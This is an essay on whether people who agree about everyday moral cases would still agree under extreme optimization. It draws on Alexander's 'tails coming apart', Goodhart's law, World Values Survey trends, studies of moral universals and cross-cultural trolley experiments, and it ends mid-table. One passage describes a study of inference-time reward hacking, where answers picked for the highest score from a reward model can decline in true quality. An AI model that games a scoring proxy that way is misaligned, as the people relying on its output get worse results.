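# Whether moral agreement on ordinary cases survives extreme optimization pressure

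## What the question is and where it came from

People with very different moral outlooks give the same answer to many everyday moral questions. They agree, for example, that stealing from the poor is wrong and that looking after a sick relative is good. Moral philosophers and, more recently, people who write about advanced AI have asked whether these people would also agree about outcomes far outside daily life that only an enormously powerful agent could bring about.

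Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) uses the classical and the negative utilitarian to show how much two people can have in common, down to their style of thinking, and still want opposite things once each view has unlimited means. A classical utilitarian believes that happiness is good and suffering is bad, and that enough happiness makes up for suffering. A negative utilitarian believes that only suffering counts. Two friends who hold these views might never disagree about a particular case, and might give to the same charities, keep their promises and visit the same people in hospital. But the first would want an all-powerful agent to create as many blissful lives as the available matter can support, while the second would prefer a universe with nobody in it, because nobody would suffer.

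An ordinary case is the kind of choice people face in daily life, from which they formed their moral judgments. An extreme case is an outcome far outside that range, usually one that takes great power or resources to reach. The border between the two moves. A reader of the essay that made this problem well known suggested that technology has been pushing people across it since about 1800, with factory farming as one example of a question that nobody faced a few centuries ago.

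### Alexander's argument

That essay is Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), published on his blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander took the title and the starting point from *Why the tails come apart* (2014), which Gregory Lewis posted on the forum LessWrong as "Thrasymachus". Lewis noticed that when two traits are correlated, the person at the very top of one is rarely at the very top of the other. For example, the tennis players with the fastest recorded serves were good, but not the best of their time. Winning matches also takes other skills, and among the many players who serve slightly slower, someone is likely to be much better at those. Lewis had sport, income and the choice of charities in mind, and Alexander extended the idea to concepts and then to morality.

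Alexander begins with happiness. Scandinavian countries rank highest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask how much positive emotion people feel, and African countries when they ask how meaningful people find their lives. Everyone still agrees that a millionaire with a loving family and a house in the forest is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain, so the word "happiness" must mean something even though these measures rank countries differently.

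Alexander offers as a guess that children learn what "happiness" means from examples. A child sees a millionaire and hears a parent say how happy he must be, then sees a prisoner and hears the opposite. After enough examples, she can use the word. But the millionaire has both a high opinion of his life and plenty of positive emotion, while the prisoner has neither, so she cannot tell from the examples which of the two happiness consists of. She still learns some rule, and which one she learns may depend on accidents of how she started out.

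Alexander then imagines two people who learned from the same examples but fitted slightly different rules to them. Mr. Red gives more weight to life satisfaction and puts Finland at 5 and Costa Rica at 4. Ms. Green gives more weight to positive emotion and puts Costa Rica at 5 and Finland at 4.5. Both immediately say that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea. If their rules differ only a little, they might agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and never find out that they mean different things by the word. Averaging the two rules would not obviously settle the matter, because it assumes that life satisfaction and positive emotion are both measurable and equally important, and Red and Green disagree about their importance.

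Alexander argues that morality works the same way. Everyone learned it from the same ordinary cases, and a moral system sounds plausible largely because it fits them. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who think in terms of rules all approve of giving to charity, each for their own reason. But those reasons, followed far enough, lead to very different outcomes. Alexander's examples are a universe tiled with rats on heroin, an eternity of hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and universal libertarianism.

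Alexander then replaces the picture he borrowed from Lewis, a cloud of correlated scores, with the rail map of the San Francisco Bay Area. He thinks the believer would find the utilitarian's favourite universe abominable. In Lewis's picture, that universe would rank near the top of the believer's list, just as the person with the strongest grip still has a strong arm. On the rail map, several lines share a route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so a passenger who travels only that stretch doesn't need to know which line the train belongs to. Beyond West Oakland, the Red Line ends in Richmond and the Green Line in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

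The map implies a much stronger claim than the correlated scores do, and Alexander gives less support for it. Lewis's point follows from fairly weak statistical assumptions. No comparable argument shows that moral outlooks must diverge as sharply as railway lines, and Alexander says he does not know how to describe this mathematically. The destinations are caricatures, and the essay contains no data on what believers or utilitarians would say about them. Even the agreement on ordinary cases, which the shared stretch of track represents, is an empirical claim. In a discussion under Carlsmith's essay, *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, one reader pointed to politics as evidence that ordinary people in ordinary situations already have diverging values.

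The logical core of the argument is older, and it is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* describes a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke published in 1982. Suppose someone has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 and now works out that 68 plus 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quaddition", an operation that matches addition for small numbers and gives 5 for anything bigger. No sum the person has done so far rules that out, because any finite set of examples fits many rules.

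But nobody who learns to add goes on to quadd. People who see the same few sums continue them in the same way, presumably because they have similar brains and similar teachers. The main question seems to be whether moral concepts work like this too. Shared examples and a shared human nature may be enough to keep people agreeing far beyond the cases they learned from if moral concepts resemble addition, but they won't be if moral concepts resemble happiness as Alexander describes it. Carlsmith grants that humans have similar bodies, genes, ways of thinking and upbringing, but replies that nobody has yet shown these similarities to be enough.

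### Value functions, proxies and pressure

A value function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers meaning better outcomes according to some person or theory. Mr. Red's, for example, gives Finland a 5. This is an idealization, since people do not carry a table of scores in their heads. The *Reducing Goodhart* discussion quotes the objection that inferring any values from a human requires theoretical choices, such as what to do when the person says different things on different days.

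Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects outcomes for a high score. The simplest way to vary it is to pick the best of n options and change n. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study this procedure in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. A language model produces n answers to a question, a second model scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. Picking the best of 1,000 answers applies more pressure than picking the best of four. An agent that could rearrange all the matter within its reach would have far more options to choose from than any parent, voter or government has ever had.

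A proxy is a value function that someone optimizes in place of a similar one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball coach who drafts players by height alone, using height as a proxy for ability.

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once somebody optimizes it. For example, when a school drills its pupils for a test, their scores can rise without their learning any more. The economist Charles Goodhart originally remarked in 1975, in a discussion of monetary policy, that a statistical pattern that has held so far is likely to break down once somebody uses it "for control purposes". Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit the more familiar wording, about a measure becoming a target, to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

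How much damage this does varies a lot. Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish three forms. In the benign form, the proxy becomes less and less informative, but the true goal still reaches its maximum. In the weak form, the goal stays below its maximum, and in the strong form, pressure on the proxy drives the goal to its minimum. Khalaf and colleagues show that as n increases, the true quality of the chosen answer can rise and then fall, though under other conditions it keeps rising.

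This bears on moral agreement because one person's values can be a proxy for another's, even if nobody would choose them as one. If a powerful agent maximizes Ms. Green's value function, Mr. Red is in the coach's position, because something that used to correlate with what he wanted is now under extreme pressure. Carlsmith makes this connection explicitly. Writers on AI risk often argue that a machine with slightly wrong values would ruin the future, and he asks why the same argument wouldn't apply to humans whose values differ slightly from each other's. Grip and arm strength look roughly like the benign form of Goodhart's law, and Alexander's rail map illustrates the strong form. The map is closest to what *Embedded Agency* calls extremal Goodhart, where optimization goes beyond the range in which the correlation held. Under weak pressure there may be no sign of a problem, which would also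 explain why Red and Green never noticed one.

### Three senses in which agreement could survive

Moral agreement could be said to survive if both sides would still choose the same best outcome. This is a demanding standard. Even grip strength and arm strength fail it, since the person with the strongest grip may not have the strongest arm. To test it, one can give two people, or two AI judges, the same pool of options, see whether they pick the same winner, and then repeat the test with a larger pool. For moral theories, one can work out what each recommends when resources are vast. But failing this standard may matter very little. If one side would make the whole world like Finland and the other would make it like Costa Rica, each could live quite happily in the other's utopia.

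Or one could mean that each side would find the other's choice acceptable. Rankings alone cannot show this, because a second choice may be nearly as good as the first or a catastrophe. We also need to know how bad each side finds the other's favourite outcome compared with something fixed, such as the world as it is now or a world with nothing of value in it. The usual example of a worthless world is a universe that an AI has converted into paperclips. A reader in the *Reducing Goodhart* discussion gave the example of Alice and Bob. In normal life, the things Alice chooses to do don't usually leave Bob worse off in his own judgment. But if Alice became dictator of the universe and filled the galaxies with whatever she likes best, Bob might be as unhappy as he would be with paperclips. The reader claimed only that this was possible. Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would do far better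 than paperclips by each other's standards, but he states this as an opinion and does not argue for it at length.

The difference between these two senses matters in practice. One reader of Alexander's essay proposed collecting all the value functions that fit ordinary cases, putting them on a common scale, and choosing the option whose lowest score is highest. This proposal aims for an outcome everybody can accept and gives up on finding one that everybody considers best. The reader expected the result to be no worse than the ordinary world. That holds if something like the ordinary world remains available and the common scale is fair, but people who weigh things differently may well disagree about which scale is fair.

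The remaining possibility is that people have no settled judgments about extreme cases, and so have nothing definite to agree or disagree about. Alexander describes something like this in himself. His morality requires him to follow the Red Line and the Green Line together, so every destination past West Oakland repels him. One reader answered such dilemmas with "mu", rejecting the question on the grounds that moral rules only ever worked inside the world that produced them. Another objected that a person with no real moral system would shrug at these outcomes, whereas Alexander is disgusted by them. The commenter gjm replied that disgust is a first reaction, and that a person can react strongly to both options and still, after careful thought, have no view on which is worse.

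gjm also suggested a test. Imagine rerunning someone's life from today up to the moment they answer a question. If the answer changes from one run to the next because of their mood or some other irrelevant detail, they have no real opinion on it, even though one can get them to state one. Researchers can't rerun a life. They can put the same question to the same person some weeks apart, or vary its wording and order at random among similar people, and compare the results with those for ordinary cases. If answers about extreme cases turn out to be much less stable, then a survey that finds people divided over them may have measured mostly noise, and so may one that finds them united.

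### Whose problem it is

Alexander limits this difficulty to ethical subjectivists like himself, who think that morality has something to do with our own conception of it. If a rule departs from most of what people mean by morality, they no longer have grounds to call it the right rule. Someone who believes that goodness is a fact about the world, independent of anyone's concept of it, can simply do what is actually good.

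That seems right about which outcome a person ought to aim for, but it does less to settle what people would choose. Even if there is a moral truth, two people who agree on every ordinary case can still disagree about what it requires in an extreme one, and at least one of them is mistaken. Realists have reasons to expect that reflection would reduce such mistakes, and anti-realists have reasons to doubt it, but someone with the power to remake the world could act long before the reflection was finished.

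## What surveys show about everyday moral agreement

Alexander's argument assumes that people agree about ordinary cases. The evidence on this seems to conflict. Researchers comparing national opinion surveys find that countries' values have moved apart since the 1980s, but those looking for kinds of behaviour that everybody approves of find them almost everywhere.

### The World Values Survey

Most of the survey evidence comes from the World Values Survey, which has run since 1981 and uses a standard questionnaire around the world. Its interviewers have spoken to more than 450,000 people in 120 countries, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's. The survey has finished seven waves, each lasting several years. The eighth began in January 2024, and the World Values Survey (2025) planned to cover more than 80 countries in it.

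The sampling rules require at least 1,000 completed interviews per country, according to the survey catalogue of IHSN, a network of organisations that work on household surveys. WVS Indonesia explains that interviewers usually visit people at home. Each wave uses a new sample, so the survey follows countries over time but not individuals.

Two kinds of question matter most here. In one, people rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable something is, such as divorce or cheating on taxes. In the other, they choose up to five qualities that are especially important for children to learn at home, from a list that includes obedience, hard work and unselfishness.

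The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarized the answers in two dimensions. The first runs from traditional to secular values and mainly reflects how much religion and traditional authority matter to people. The second runs from survival to self-expression values. People at the survival end put physical and economic security first, while those at the other end care more about personal freedom, tolerance and having a say in decisions. Welzel later developed a related scale of "emancipative" values, which contrasts individual freedom with obedience to the group.

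### Where countries have moved apart

*Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (2026) discusses an analysis of 40 questions asked in all seven survey waves. For the 76 countries that took part at least twice, the researchers converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them by country for each question. They measured the spread between countries as the standard deviation of these averages. Between 1981 and 2022, the spread tended to grow for 27 of the 40 questions.

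The spread between countries grew by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of obedience in children. The other three questions on which countries diverged most were divorce, suicide and abortion. All seven are closely related to Welzel's emancipative values. The article also reports a 28% rise across all 40 questions, but this looks like a misreading of the original analysis, in which 0.28 is the median correlation between time and spread.

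Australia and Pakistan have moved in opposite directions on whether obedience is an important quality in a child. When interviewers first asked, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis chose it. In the most recent data, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. Views can also diverge while moving in the same direction. Between 2000 and about 2020, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

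New countries have joined the survey, which could by itself make the world look more varied. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with 33 countries that had data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, and again found that values were further apart in the later decades than in the 1990s. But they found no significant difference between the 2000s and the 2010s, and the spread on the seven most divergent questions levelled off over the last three waves. Newer data may show whether that lasts. Interviewing for the eighth wave was planned to run into 2026, and the European Values Study's *Survey 2026*, a sister project, started fieldwork only in December 2025.

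*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) covers 150 unwritten rules for behavior in daily situations, based on answers from 25,422 people in 90 societies. It reports that these minor rules also differ between societies and have generally loosened.

People everywhere have to deal with divorce, disobedient children and gay relatives, but their judgments about these differ widely, so agreement on ordinary cases cannot be taken for granted.

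### What almost everyone approves of

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) starts from the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. If this is right, seven kinds of behaviour should count as good in every society: helping relatives, helping one's group, repaying favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property.

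To test the prediction, they turned to ethnographies, the accounts that anthropologists write after living among a people. They selected 60 societies from around the world and collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. For each paragraph, they decided whether the people it describes considered any of the seven behaviours good or bad. This gave 962 judgments, of which 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of the Pacific, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk described respect for property as good.

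This is strong evidence that no society in the sample simply condemns kindness to relatives or praises cowardice, but I am more cautious about the 99.9% figure.

The coders counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. The categories are also very broad. Nearly every society respected property, but societies differed over who could own what, and some allowed slavery. The coding instructions describe respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least", so a society that regularly raided its neighbours could still count as respecting property.

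The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a comment published with the study, mentioned utilitarian friends who think kinship has no special moral weight, and anarchists who reject deference to superiors. Curry and colleagues replied that they had looked for such views and found none, which suggests that the people who hold them are outliers. That is a reasonable defence of a theory about humanity in general, but Carlsmith's example of diverging values is about two utilitarians, and ethnographies of whole societies are unlikely to record people like them.

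Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer to extend the search to 256 societies. They listed words associated with each behaviour, such as "clan" for family and "birthright" for property, and counted them in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. Regions of the world differed only slightly. However, the method produces many false positives. Human readers had found family values in 138 of the paragraphs from the original 60 societies. A statistical model based on the word counts identified 110 of these, but also 469 paragraphs in which the readers had found none.

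The table shows the share of societies in which each method found the value at least once.

| Behaviour | Human readers, 60 societies | Word counts, same 60 | Word counts, 196 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping relatives | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocating | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Respecting superiors | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Dividing resources fairly | 15% | 58% | 43% |
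| Respecting property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

The figure for fairness is probably low in part because the records have gaps and the readers counted only divisions that settled or prevented a dispute. The two studies also share an author and an archive, so the second is only partly an independent check on the first.

Alfano and colleagues also found apparent counter-examples. Some Pashtun adults encouraged children to steal from other houses and saw success as a sign of self-reliance. Bedouin were proud of stealing an enemy's cattle. The !Kung San of southern Africa attached no value to fighting, and their heroes were healers. The researchers think that in these cases one cooperative value competes with another. They may be right, but this explanation makes the claim of universality hard to refute, because any theft that people admire can count as a case of bravery outweighing property.

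### Shared rankings

*Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compares the average importance that people in different nations give to ten types of values. Respondents rated 56 or 57 individual values, such as honesty, wealth and social justice, as guiding principles in their own lives, on a scale from -1 (opposed to their principles) to 7 (of supreme importance).

In 13 representative or nearly representative samples, people rated benevolence, which includes helpfulness, honesty and loyalty, as the most important type of value. Self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself) and universalism (which includes equality and social justice) came next, and power came last. Schoolteachers in 56 nations and students in 54 produced nearly the same order. A nation's ratings typically correlated at about 0.9 with the average of the other nations, where 1 would be a perfect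 match. The main exception was Africa, where the figure for students was 0.73. Black African samples put conformity first and gave unusually little weight to self-direction.

The supplement by Curry and colleagues also lists an older study in which people from India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia rated antisocial acts. They broadly agreed on how far to tolerate each act and how much punishment it deserved.

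But groups can differ in important ways even when their ratings are highly correlated. Teachers' and students' average ratings had a correlation of 0.93, but the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten types of value. Teachers cared more about security and tradition, for example, and students cared more about pleasure and achievement. Correlations also ignore the size of the gaps between values' ratings. If people in one country rated benevolence far above power and people in another rated it only slightly above, the correlation could still be perfect.

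People may also rank values differently when they have to choose between them. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* (2025) used best-worst scaling, in which people pick the most and least important items from short lists and so cannot rate everything highly. Tradition came first in both 2018 and 2022, although it was near the bottom of Schwartz and Bardi's list. By 2022, universalism and self-direction were among the least preferred values. The study covers one country in a region that was already an exception, so the method may explain only part of the difference.

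### Approval and priorities

Both sets of findings can be true because people can approve of the same things and still rank them differently. The philosopher David Wong gives an example from the Confucian tradition in another comment on Curry's study. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, taught that when righteousness and a father's wishes conflict, the son should follow righteousness. Both men valued family loyalty and justice, so a coder would have recorded the same two positive judgments for each.

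Curry and colleagues had the impression that societies differ in whether they put family or the group first. They could not test this because they had recorded only whether a value was present and had not measured its strength.

Some of the divergence in the World Values Survey is probably also of this kind. Respondents may choose only five qualities for children, so an Australian who leaves out obedience may still think it is good but consider five other qualities more important. The answers about homosexuality are harder to explain this way. Someone who considers it never justifiable and someone who considers it always justifiable have reached opposite verdicts on the same act. They may both value tradition and personal freedom and weigh them differently, but the survey doesn't show this.

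The premise of Alexander's argument seems to hold for fewer cases than he suggests. People nearly everywhere approve of looking after relatives, returning favours and leaving their neighbours' property alone, but they agree much less about sex, death and parental authority.

Even where people agree, questions about approval leave out most of what we would need to predict their choices in extreme cases. Suppose a woman's value function is V = ax + by, where x is the amount of help her relatives get and y is the amount strangers get. If she says that both kinds of help are good, we learn that a and b are positive. If she adds that an hour spent helping family matters more than an hour spent helping strangers, we learn that a is larger than b. Her trade-off rate, the amount of help for strangers she would give up for one more unit of help for relatives, is a/b, which could still be 1.1 or 100.

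Two people with those two rates would agree that a man should visit his sick mother, but they might disagree about whether a rich man should leave his money to his children or to a hospital abroad. Importance ratings don't establish a person's trade-off rate either. Someone who gives family a 6 and strangers a 5 doesn't necessarily trade them off at 6 to 5, because nobody told her how much help for each to compare. Experiments that force a choice come closer to measuring the rate. In one of them, the Moral Machine, countries fall into clusters that give different weights to the same considerations.

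The formula also assumes that each extra unit of help is worth as much as the last, which may be false. One person might rate security as supremely important because she wants a lock on her door and police who come when she calls, but want no more security once she has those. Another might give the same rating and welcome any amount of surveillance that reduced crime a little further. Their ratings wouldn't show this difference, and only a few surveys, such as those about ideal lives, measure how much of a good thing people would want.

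Agreement on a word can also hide disagreement about what it requires. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, who also commented on Curry's study, describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The player who did more work thought it fairer to split the earnings in proportion to the work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer. Both would presumably have told an interviewer that they believed in fairness.

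### Translation, scales and averages

Schwartz and Bardi used 39 language versions of their questionnaire and checked them by back-translation, in which a second translator translates the text back into the original language for comparison. They also tested whether people's answers formed the expected pattern, with related values rated similarly. In six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, they could not tell several types of value apart. They accept that rating abstract values without context doesn't suit everyone, and that unreliable answers probably explain part of the African exception.

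People in some countries also use the top of a scale more freely than people elsewhere. Schwartz and Bardi corrected for this by shifting each sample's ratings so that they centred on 4. This makes the order of values easier to compare, but it hides whether one nation cares more about all of them. Converting the World Values Survey's answers to a scale from 0 to 1 does not correct for differences in how people use the scale. People interviewed at home by a stranger may also be careful about what they say on homosexuality or prostitution, especially where tolerance is unpopular. Part of the measured divergence could therefore come from differences in what people feel free to say.

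The choice of questions affects the result at least as much. Researchers ask about euthanasia because people disagree about it, and have little reason to ask whether it is fine to push a child into a river. Curry and colleagues, on the other hand, picked seven behaviours that their theory predicted everyone would approve of. Neither selection is a fair sample of the moral judgments people make in a week, so there is no evidence for a figure like Alexander's 99.9%, which he offered only as an illustration about happiness.

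National averages can also hide disagreement within a country. A country can score 0.5 on divorce because everyone is lukewarm about it or because half the population accepts it and half condemns it. The study that found growing differences between countries found no general trend in disagreement within them. It did find that countries whose citizens agree more with each other, such as Sweden and Ghana, tend to have average views further from those of the rest of the world. South Africa and India can look typical partly because their internal differences cancel out in the average.

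Cooperman (2026) reports in *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* that Americans are the most likely of the 25 nationalities to consider their fellow citizens' morality bad. Such opinions don't show how much people agree about morality, because two neighbours can have the same standards and each think the other fails to live up to them.

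## Trolley experiments across cultures

Sacrificial dilemmas are hypothetical choices in which harming one person saves several, so people must trade off one thing they value against another. The best known is the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967.

Trolley experiments test whether moral agreement survives in cases slightly outside everyday experience. People don't encounter runaway trolleys in daily life, but the cases aren't extreme, since only a few lives are at stake and the person choosing has no unusual power.

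### Switch, loop and footbridge

In each of the three standard versions, a runaway vehicle is about to kill five people on a track, and a bystander can save them by an act that kills one other person. In the switch case, he diverts the vehicle to a side track, where it kills the one person. In the loop case, the side track leads back to the five, who survive only because the vehicle hits the one person and stops. In the footbridge case, he pushes a large man off a bridge, whose body slows the vehicle.

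Each of the three cases sets five lives against one, so anyone who cared only about the number of deaths would answer them all the same way. The cases differ in personal force, meaning whether the bystander uses his own strength against the victim, and in intention. In the switch case, the death is a side effect, and the plan would work just as well if the side track were empty. In the footbridge case, the plan needs the man's body to stop the trolley. According to the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause harm as a side effect of doing good even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The doctrine allows an army to bomb a weapons factory knowing that civilians nearby will die, but forbids bombing civilians to end the war sooner.

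| Case | Is the death a means of saving the five? | Does the bystander use personal force? | Average approval in 42 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | No | 81% |
| Loop | Disputed | No | 72% |
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes | 51% |

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) reported the percentages in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. They put the three cases on the Moral Machine, a popular website about the ethics of self-driving cars, and asked visitors what the bystander should do. About 70,000 people answered all three, in ten languages.

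In all 42 countries, people were most willing to sacrifice someone in the switch case, less willing in the loop case and least willing in the footbridge case. An earlier project covering 19 countries found a significant difference between switch and loop in only 11 of them, probably because its samples were small.

Approval levels varied across countries much more than the ranking of the three dilemmas did. Americans were among the Westerners most willing to sacrifice one person, and people in China and Japan were among the least willing in Asia, so comparing only these countries exaggerates the difference between East and West. The gap in approval between switch and loop was small, and it was about the same size in every country with a large sample. The gap between loop and footbridge was about twice as big, and it varied most among the countries with the most data. Noise would cause more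 variation among countries with less data, so culture probably affects how much worse people find it to push someone.

Awad and colleagues found that approval of the sacrifice was higher in countries with high relational mobility, where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones. The correlations were between 0.56 and 0.67, and held after controlling for wealth, religiosity and individualism. Other research has shown that people trust someone less if he endorses the sacrifice. Losing trust may hurt him more where he has to keep the friends he has than where he can find new ones. If this explanation is right, some of the variation between countries comes from the social consequences of an answer and has little to do with how much people there value five lives. But the research on trust comes from Western countries, and nobody had checked whether the same holds where relational mobility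 is low.

The participants were volunteers. Of the roughly 20,000 who gave demographic details, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Young, educated internet users may differ less from country to country than the general population does, which would make countries look more alike than they are.

A national order also doesn't show that each citizen shares it. If nobody reversed the order, the averages imply that 51% of people would act in all three cases and 19% in none. About 70% would then give the same answer in every case, and the worldwide pattern would come entirely from the other 30%.

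### Why pushing seems worse

The footbridge case differs from the switch case in both intention and force, so comparing the cases cannot separate the effects of intention from those of force. In 2009, Joshua Greene and colleagues reported from experiments in the United States that these two factors interact. Participants objected most when the plan required the victim's death and the bystander also had to use personal force.

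In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated these experiments in 45 countries, grouped into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters. They fixed their analysis in advance. Each participant rated from 1 to 9 how acceptable the sacrifice was in one trolley dilemma and in one dilemma with the same structure about a speedboat and drowning swimmers.

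Personal force made the sacrifice less acceptable in all three clusters. In the trolley dilemmas, it lowered the average rating by 0.85 points in the Eastern cluster, 1.10 in the Southern and 0.59 in the Western. Intention also mattered in all three, based on a comparison of the ordinary switch case with a footbridge case that also uses a switch.

The interaction replicated clearly only in the West. Bago and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. They required a factor above 10. For the trolley dilemmas, it was about 150 billion in the West, 9.4 in the South and 0.6 in the East. The speedboat dilemmas also gave strong evidence in the West, but little or no evidence elsewhere.

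This leaves the question open for the East and South. The researchers wanted 1,800 participants per cluster, but had only 323 in the East and 690 in the South after exclusions. They excluded 81% of the 27,502 people who took part, most often for already knowing such dilemmas. When they included the people who already knew them, the Southern trolley evidence became very strong. When they excluded nobody, the Eastern trolley evidence also became strong, but the speedboat results stayed inconclusive in both clusters. More people in the East also found the dilemmas confusing, and the speedboat story was originally written for Americans.

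### Small-scale societies

Both projects reached internet users, most of them well educated. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) compared eight small societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and gardeners with Los Angeles and a rural community in Eastern Europe. The 322 participants heard short stories about someone who hit a person, poisoned a well, stole a bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions he acted on purpose or had a motive, and in others it was an accident or he had a reason to avoid it.

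Overall, the odds of a judgment one point harsher on a five-point scale were five times higher when the act was intentional. But intent had no significant overall effect among the Yasawa of Fiji or the Himba of southern Africa, and its effect was largest in the two Western communities. Of the acts in the stories, participants judged poisoning a well the worst on average, yet intent mattered a great deal in that case to people in Los Angeles and little or not at all to the Hadza, Himba and Yasawa.

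Barrett and colleagues studied intent by comparing deliberate acts with accidents, whereas the bystander in the trolley problem always acts deliberately and the question is whether he needs the victim's death. Their results therefore don't contradict the shared order of the trolley cases, but they make it risky to assume that a distinction found in many industrialized countries is universal. The societies agreed more about excuses. Virtually all of them judged it much less bad to hit someone in self-defence, or to reach a bucket and put out a fire.

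Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, presented the trolley cases in a village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito people in Nicaragua. Of those who heard the switch case, 94% said they would act, and 78% of those who heard the footbridge case said they would push. When the researchers rewrote the dilemmas around a cattle stampede, 94% said they would close a gate, but only 62% said they would push a man into the gap. Approval was higher than in any of the 42 countries in every scenario except the stampede push, where it was slightly below Vietnam's footbridge figure.

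When 120 villagers later rated the bystander's decision from 1 to 5, the switch and footbridge cases received almost the same score, 3.70 and 3.64, so the villagers seem to share the usual ordering of the two cases weakly, if at all. In the first study, 47 people took part in two rounds, usually at least a week apart, and the share who refused to act rose from 8.5% to 27.7%. This is a rough measure of stability, because some of them heard a different dilemma the second time and each round followed unrelated interviews. Still, it suggests that a person's answer on one occasion can be a poor guide to any settled view.

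Winking and Koster describe a study in which the Yali of Papua, Indonesia, by contrast, chose to sacrifice one man less often than any other group on record, apparently because his relatives would take revenge. If that was their reason, the Yali who refused were thinking about consequences, as psychologists usually assume people who pull the lever are. One participant in Nicaragua approved of the sacrifice partly because burying five people would be so much work.

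Researchers routinely call the decision to sacrifice one person to save several "utilitarian" and the decision not to "deontological", after moral theories based on outcomes and on duties. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, argues that ordinary people who approve of the sacrifice are mostly applying common-sense moral ideas and don't have a utilitarian outlook. Results from Bago and colleagues support him. Approval of the sacrifice correlated at 0.40 to 0.45 with a general willingness to harm some people for the greater good, but at only 0.05 to 0.20 with impartial concern for everyone's welfare. Two people who would both pull the lever might therefore want very different outcomes for the world.

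### Hypothetical answers and real choices

People may not act the way they say they would in an imaginary trolley dilemma. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) had students answer ten hypothetical dilemmas and then, a week or two later, brought them one at a time to a laboratory with two cages of mice. An experimenter told each student that a machine would give five mice a very painful shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to a single mouse instead. The shocks were fake, but the students didn't know that. For comparison, 83 other students only read about the situation and said what they would do.

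People who only imagined the mice were twice as likely to spare the single mouse as the 192 students who faced real ones. The students' earlier hypothetical answers did not predict whether they pressed the button, but those who had favoured sacrifice on paper pressed it sooner and had fewer doubts, according to the British Psychological Society's *Psychology’s favourite moral thought experiment doesn’t predict real-world behaviour*.

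Colman (2019) replied that people may treat mice differently from humans in such dilemmas. Later experiments with human victims have found more evidence that hypothetical answers predict real choices. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, recruited 301 people who had answered trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier and gave them similar choices in which the trolley destroyed other participants' one-dollar bonuses. Their earlier answers significantly predicted their new choices. Dickinson also cites a 2025 experiment by Bostyn's group with painful but safe shocks to people, in which hypothetical answers had some predictive power.

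Hypothetical answers seem to predict conduct somewhat, at least when the stakes are low, such as a dollar rather than a life. None of this tests the shared order of the cases. The mouse experiment had only one version, which resembles the switch case and involves no pushing. It does suggest that survey approval, such as the 81% for the switch case, could be quite different if the choice were real.

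### Who makes the choice

Approval also depends on whose decision people are judging. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) asked 1,002 American adults about a mine train that will kill four miners unless someone diverts it towards one. Each participant read one of four versions of the scenario.

| Whose decision participants judged | Permissible to divert | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
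| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that the company's engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

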